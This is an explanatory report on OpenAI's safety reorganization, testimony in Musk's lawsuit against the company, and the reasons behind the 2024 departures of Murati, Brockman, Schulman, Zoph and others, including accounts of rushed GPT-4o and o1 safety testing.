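OpenAI said it was reorganizing its safety work. It brought in new leaders for Preparedness, set up a board-level safety and security committee in May 2024, and added Kolter to the board in August. There is a reasonable case for spreading alignment researchers among the people who build models, because they can test their ideas on the newest systems and influence them before release. Even Kokotajlo said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could work on similar projects. But this arrangement leaves no leader whose main job is to demand compute for long-term research.

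OpenAI closed another such team, AGI Readiness, in late 2024. The team studied whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. Rosie Campbell, one of its members, described its closure in court on May 7, 2026, as a witness for Elon Musk. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, was suing the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports Campbell's testimony that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but that over time the company became "more like a product-focused organization". OpenAI offered members of her team the chance to find other jobs there. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

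Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, wrote that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and also disband Superalignment, but Superalignment had closed about half a year earlier. Either she or the reporter conflated the two events. The error does not affect her account of her own team.

Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that building AGI probably required a great deal of money, which supports the company's case for selling products. She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That helped OpenAI against Musk, but OpenAI could be safer than xAI and still care less about safety than it used to.

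Kolter gave the most direct reply, testifying that it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety". He was well placed to judge as the director who knew most about the subject, but he was also a defense witness for a company he helped oversee. He joined the board three months after the Superalignment team closed, so he could not speak from experience about the team's struggle for compute.

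The trial produced less evidence about the models OpenAI had already released. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Their expert on nonprofit governance condemned such conduct, but he had been asked to assume the allegation was true.

KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that on May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict was based on the filing deadline, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had neglected safety or whether its models were safe.

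## Why did Mira Murati and other executives leave?

Murati said she was leaving OpenAI to make time for her own "exploration", and she later founded a rival AI company. Unnamed colleagues described infighting and rushed launches in her last months there, but her spokesperson denied that she left because of stress or management trouble. She has since testified that she distrusted Altman in 2023, yet she helped bring him back that November and worked under him for another ten months. Of the executives who left or went on leave in August and September 2024, only Schulman is known to have given a safety-related reason.

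### Brockman, Schulman and Deng

When The Information broke the news about Brockman, Schulman and Deng in August 2024, its reporters wrote that the three moves "appear to be unrelated to one another", but also saw them as a sign that OpenAI's leadership had not yet settled after the ouster. They were right to treat the moves separately, since Deng had left "in recent months", according to the South China Morning Post, and nothing public connects him with the disputes around the other two.

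Schulman wrote on X that he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. In the post, which Data Center Dynamics reproduced, he also said that lack of support was not his reason for leaving and that company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", nearly the opposite of what Leike had said less than three months earlier.

Schulman was apparently less content in private. *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (Seetharaman, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that he told colleagues he was frustrated by internal conflicts, disappointed that OpenAI had failed to bring Sutskever back, and worried that its original mission was losing importance. This and his public account can both be true, since a company can fund alignment research and still be an unhappy place to do it. But Schulman had reason to be polite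 in public, and the private account comes from unnamed people, so it is hard to say how much safety influenced his decision.

Brockman called his leave a sabbatical and his "first time to relax" in nine years, but Seetharaman's sources described a management problem. As president he had no direct reports, but he joined whatever projects he liked and demanded last-minute changes to long-planned work, leaving Murati and other executives to smooth things over. Staff had urged Altman for years to rein him in. Seetharaman wrote that Altman and Brockman agreed that Brockman should take leave. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, quoted a source who said Brockman was "voluntold" to go. OpenAI told them the decision was entirely his own, and none of these accounts attributes his leave to safety concerns.

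In October, reporters at The Information wondered whether Brockman could coexist with Altman, who had "consolidated his power" in the meantime. Evidently he could, because in August 2026, amid another round of executive exits, a source described Brockman as "a founder in founder mode" who met more customers and teams than ever, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

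### Three exits in one day

On the morning of Wednesday, September 25, 2024, Murati told Altman she was leaving, and she announced it that afternoon, according to Axios' *OpenAI execs aim to reassure staff after big departures* (2024). In a post that Axios quoted, she wrote that after six and a half years she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". In her note to colleagues, she wrote warmly about Altman and placed OpenAI "at the pinnacle of AI innovation", O'Brien reported. McGrew and Zoph also published farewell notes, which Maginative linked to.

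Altman wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably". *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) also quotes him as saying he would not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt". He explained that OpenAI was announcing the exits together to make the handover smoother. Altman had until then left most technical matters to other executives, but he told staff he would oversee the technical side himself for the time being.

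The three may well have decided separately, though two of them were soon working together again. By mid-October, two unnamed sources had told The Information that Murati was trying to recruit OpenAI employees for her next venture, according to Fortune (2024). She had not told them whether it would be a new company or an existing one. It turned out to be Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup, and Zoph was one of its co-founders. He could have decided to join her after they had both resigned, so this doesn't disprove Altman's statement. Murati's recruiting makes her own explanation more believable, because someone recruiting within three weeks of resigning probably had a project in mind.

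Palazzolo and Huang wrote in The Information's newsletter that the timing "left something to be desired, to say the least", since OpenAI was in the middle of its funding round. If Altman learned of Murati's exit only that Wednesday morning, he could hardly have warned prospective investors earlier. The investors do not seem to have minded much. OpenAI's finance chief told staff that interest was "incredibly high", and the round closed at a valuation of $157 billion.

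### Turf wars, burnout and pay

Within days, The Information published a longer article, *Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn*, which attributed the exits to turf wars, burnout and pay demands. That claim is public mainly through Lessin's email to readers.

Lan Xi summarized the article more fully on the Chinese social network Weibo. According to a rough English translation of that post, The Information reported that employees thought their pay was too low for the hours they worked, and that Murati and the finance chief spent much of their time talking to staff who came to them with rival offers. Lan Xi also wrote that employees had already cashed out $1.2 billion in total, and that one researcher who left had bought a house with a swimming pool but had no time to swim in it. These details fit Lessin's summary, but a translated paraphrase is poor evidence for exact figures.

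Pay explains discontent among the staff better than it explains the departures at the top. An employee who shows the boss a rival offer is often hoping to stay for more money, and most did stay. Sherwood News counted 41 departures among the 702 people who had signed the letter backing Altman, about 6 percent. If Lan Xi's summary is right, Murati's work included dealing with other people's pay, but nobody has reported that she left over her own.

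The claim about turf wars has better support. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote on X that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1", the company's new reasoning model. Kahn and colleagues reported that Murati was often caught between the research and technical teams she ran and the commercial teams that wanted products out quickly.

Some of the friction dated from Altman's firing. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that, at a staff meeting that day, executives said they had learned of it when it was announced, except Murati, whom the board had told 12 hours earlier. Some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him. Employees later speculated that he considered her disloyal, though Murati had told staff that the two had "a strong and productive partnership".

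Murati has rejected burnout more firmly than any other explanation. Her spokesperson told Kahn and colleagues that neither burnout nor stress played any part and that she was leaving after "big wins". Unlike the claims of burnout, this denial is on the record. But it doesn't rule burnout out, because an executive who may soon be asking investors for money has good reason not to admit to being worn out.

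The departures of Murati and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, led some women at OpenAI to complain that management was doing too little to promote and keep women. Palazzolo reported this in The Information, citing two former employees and a memo that a female employee had circulated. The complaint was about the effect of the departures and does not explain why Murati and Weng left.

### Rushed launches

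Seetharaman emphasized safety more. She reported that OpenAI asked researchers to test its GPT-4o model more thoroughly than first planned but gave them only nine days. Executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024. Safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. Their first results, from incomplete data, indicated that the model was safe enough to release. A later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do something dangerous.

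OpenAI's spokeswoman told Seetharaman that a flaw in the method had inflated the later scores and that the company stood by its "medium" risk rating. She said of the article as a whole, "We don't agree with these characterizations", but acknowledged that such fast growth required adaptation. She declined to answer most of the article's specific points.

Kahn and colleagues confirmed parts of the GPT-4o story with their own sources and added that safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

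The same reporters described a similar argument over o1, which OpenAI released on September 12, less than two weeks before Murati resigned. A source said that many teams under her thought it wasn't ready, and that Altman overruled them because he wanted to impress investors. Zoph's post-training team, which makes trained models more helpful and safer, was still refining o1 after its release. In a statement OpenAI provided, board members Kolter and Paul Nakasone said the company had delivered the model safely.

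These reports are reasonable evidence that OpenAI hurried its testing, but weaker evidence about why the executives resigned. Murati herself turned the safety teams down in the GPT-4o dispute, and Kahn's earlier sources had named her and McGrew among those who refused computing power to the Superalignment team. She may have hated being put in that position, and the o1 launch may have been what finally made her leave, but no one has quoted her saying so. There is even less evidence about McGrew's reasons.

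Seetharaman also described an attempt to bring Sutskever back after he resigned in May. Murati and Brockman told him the company was in disarray and might collapse without him, and they went to his home with cards and letters from employees. Altman visited too. Sutskever indicated he was seriously considering a return, but Brockman then called to withdraw the offer because executives could not settle what his role would be or how he would work with his successor as chief scientist. If the account is accurate, Murati was trying to hold OpenAI together four months before she left.

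OpenAI's planned change to a for-profit company is another possible cause, though Altman denied at a conference in Turin that the exits were related to it. Some former employees objected to the plan. One was Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had left in May and wrote that nonprofit control was part of why she had joined. Nothing suggests that Murati shared the objection. Her startup raised about $2 billion from investors in 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion.

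### What Sutskever and Murati said under oath

In a deposition on October 1, 2025, for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman that he had sent to OpenAI's three independent directors in 2023. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever wrote the memo at the directors' request, most likely D'Angelo's, and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He believed the directors should fire Altman and had been considering this for at least a year.

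Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One section was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", and another accused Altman of lying to her about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the company's internal safety board. Sutskever had not checked these claims with the other people they named. He testified that he had fully believed what Murati told him and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

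Sutskever's deposition supports the opening of *Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn*. He confirmed under oath that his memo to the directors included the complaint that Altman pitted leaders against each other. This shows that the board had received the complaint, but not that it was fair.

It also complicates Murati's statements about the ouster. In 2024 she said she had fought the board's actions, and through a lawyer she denied approaching the board to get Altman fired. Both statements could be true if she gave Sutskever the screenshots without wanting Altman fired. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo but did not definitely remember doing so.

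Jurors heard recorded testimony from Murati in May 2026. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also said Altman had "undermined" her, though it attributes the chaos to Musk, apparently by mistake.

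In her most specific charge, Murati testified that Altman had incorrectly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This appears to be the episode in Sutskever's memo. If so, their testimonies about it do not corroborate each other, because he heard the story from her.

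Testimony under oath, even from someone who now competes with OpenAI, is better evidence than an unnamed source. It establishes that Murati had serious doubts about Altman's honesty before the ouster. It explains her resignation less well, because she had those doubts in 2023 and still chose to restore him. According to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, she said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would very likely have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She may have meant to steady the company first and leave later. The distrust may also have worn her down slowly, or it may have mattered less by 2024 than the chance to run her own company.

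### Zoph's return

In January 2026 Zoph returned to OpenAI with two colleagues from Thinking Machines, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described a dispute over how Zoph left. Murati reportedly told her staff that Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Zoph did not respond to Kahn and Goldman on the record.

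A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the moves had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". They suggested other attractions, including more computing power and the chance to work on products. Zoph was to report to Simo, who led the product side, rather than to the head of research.

Zoph later rejoined OpenAI while Altman still ran it, although many people in September 2024 had seen his resignation as another sign of a revolt against Altman. He may have had complaints when he left that OpenAI later addressed. Researchers at his level were moving between laboratories throughout this period, often for better pay or more computing power, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described the leading companies as a single connected ecosystem. A resignation without a stated grievance, like Zoph's or McGrew's, is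 therefore weak evidence of protest.
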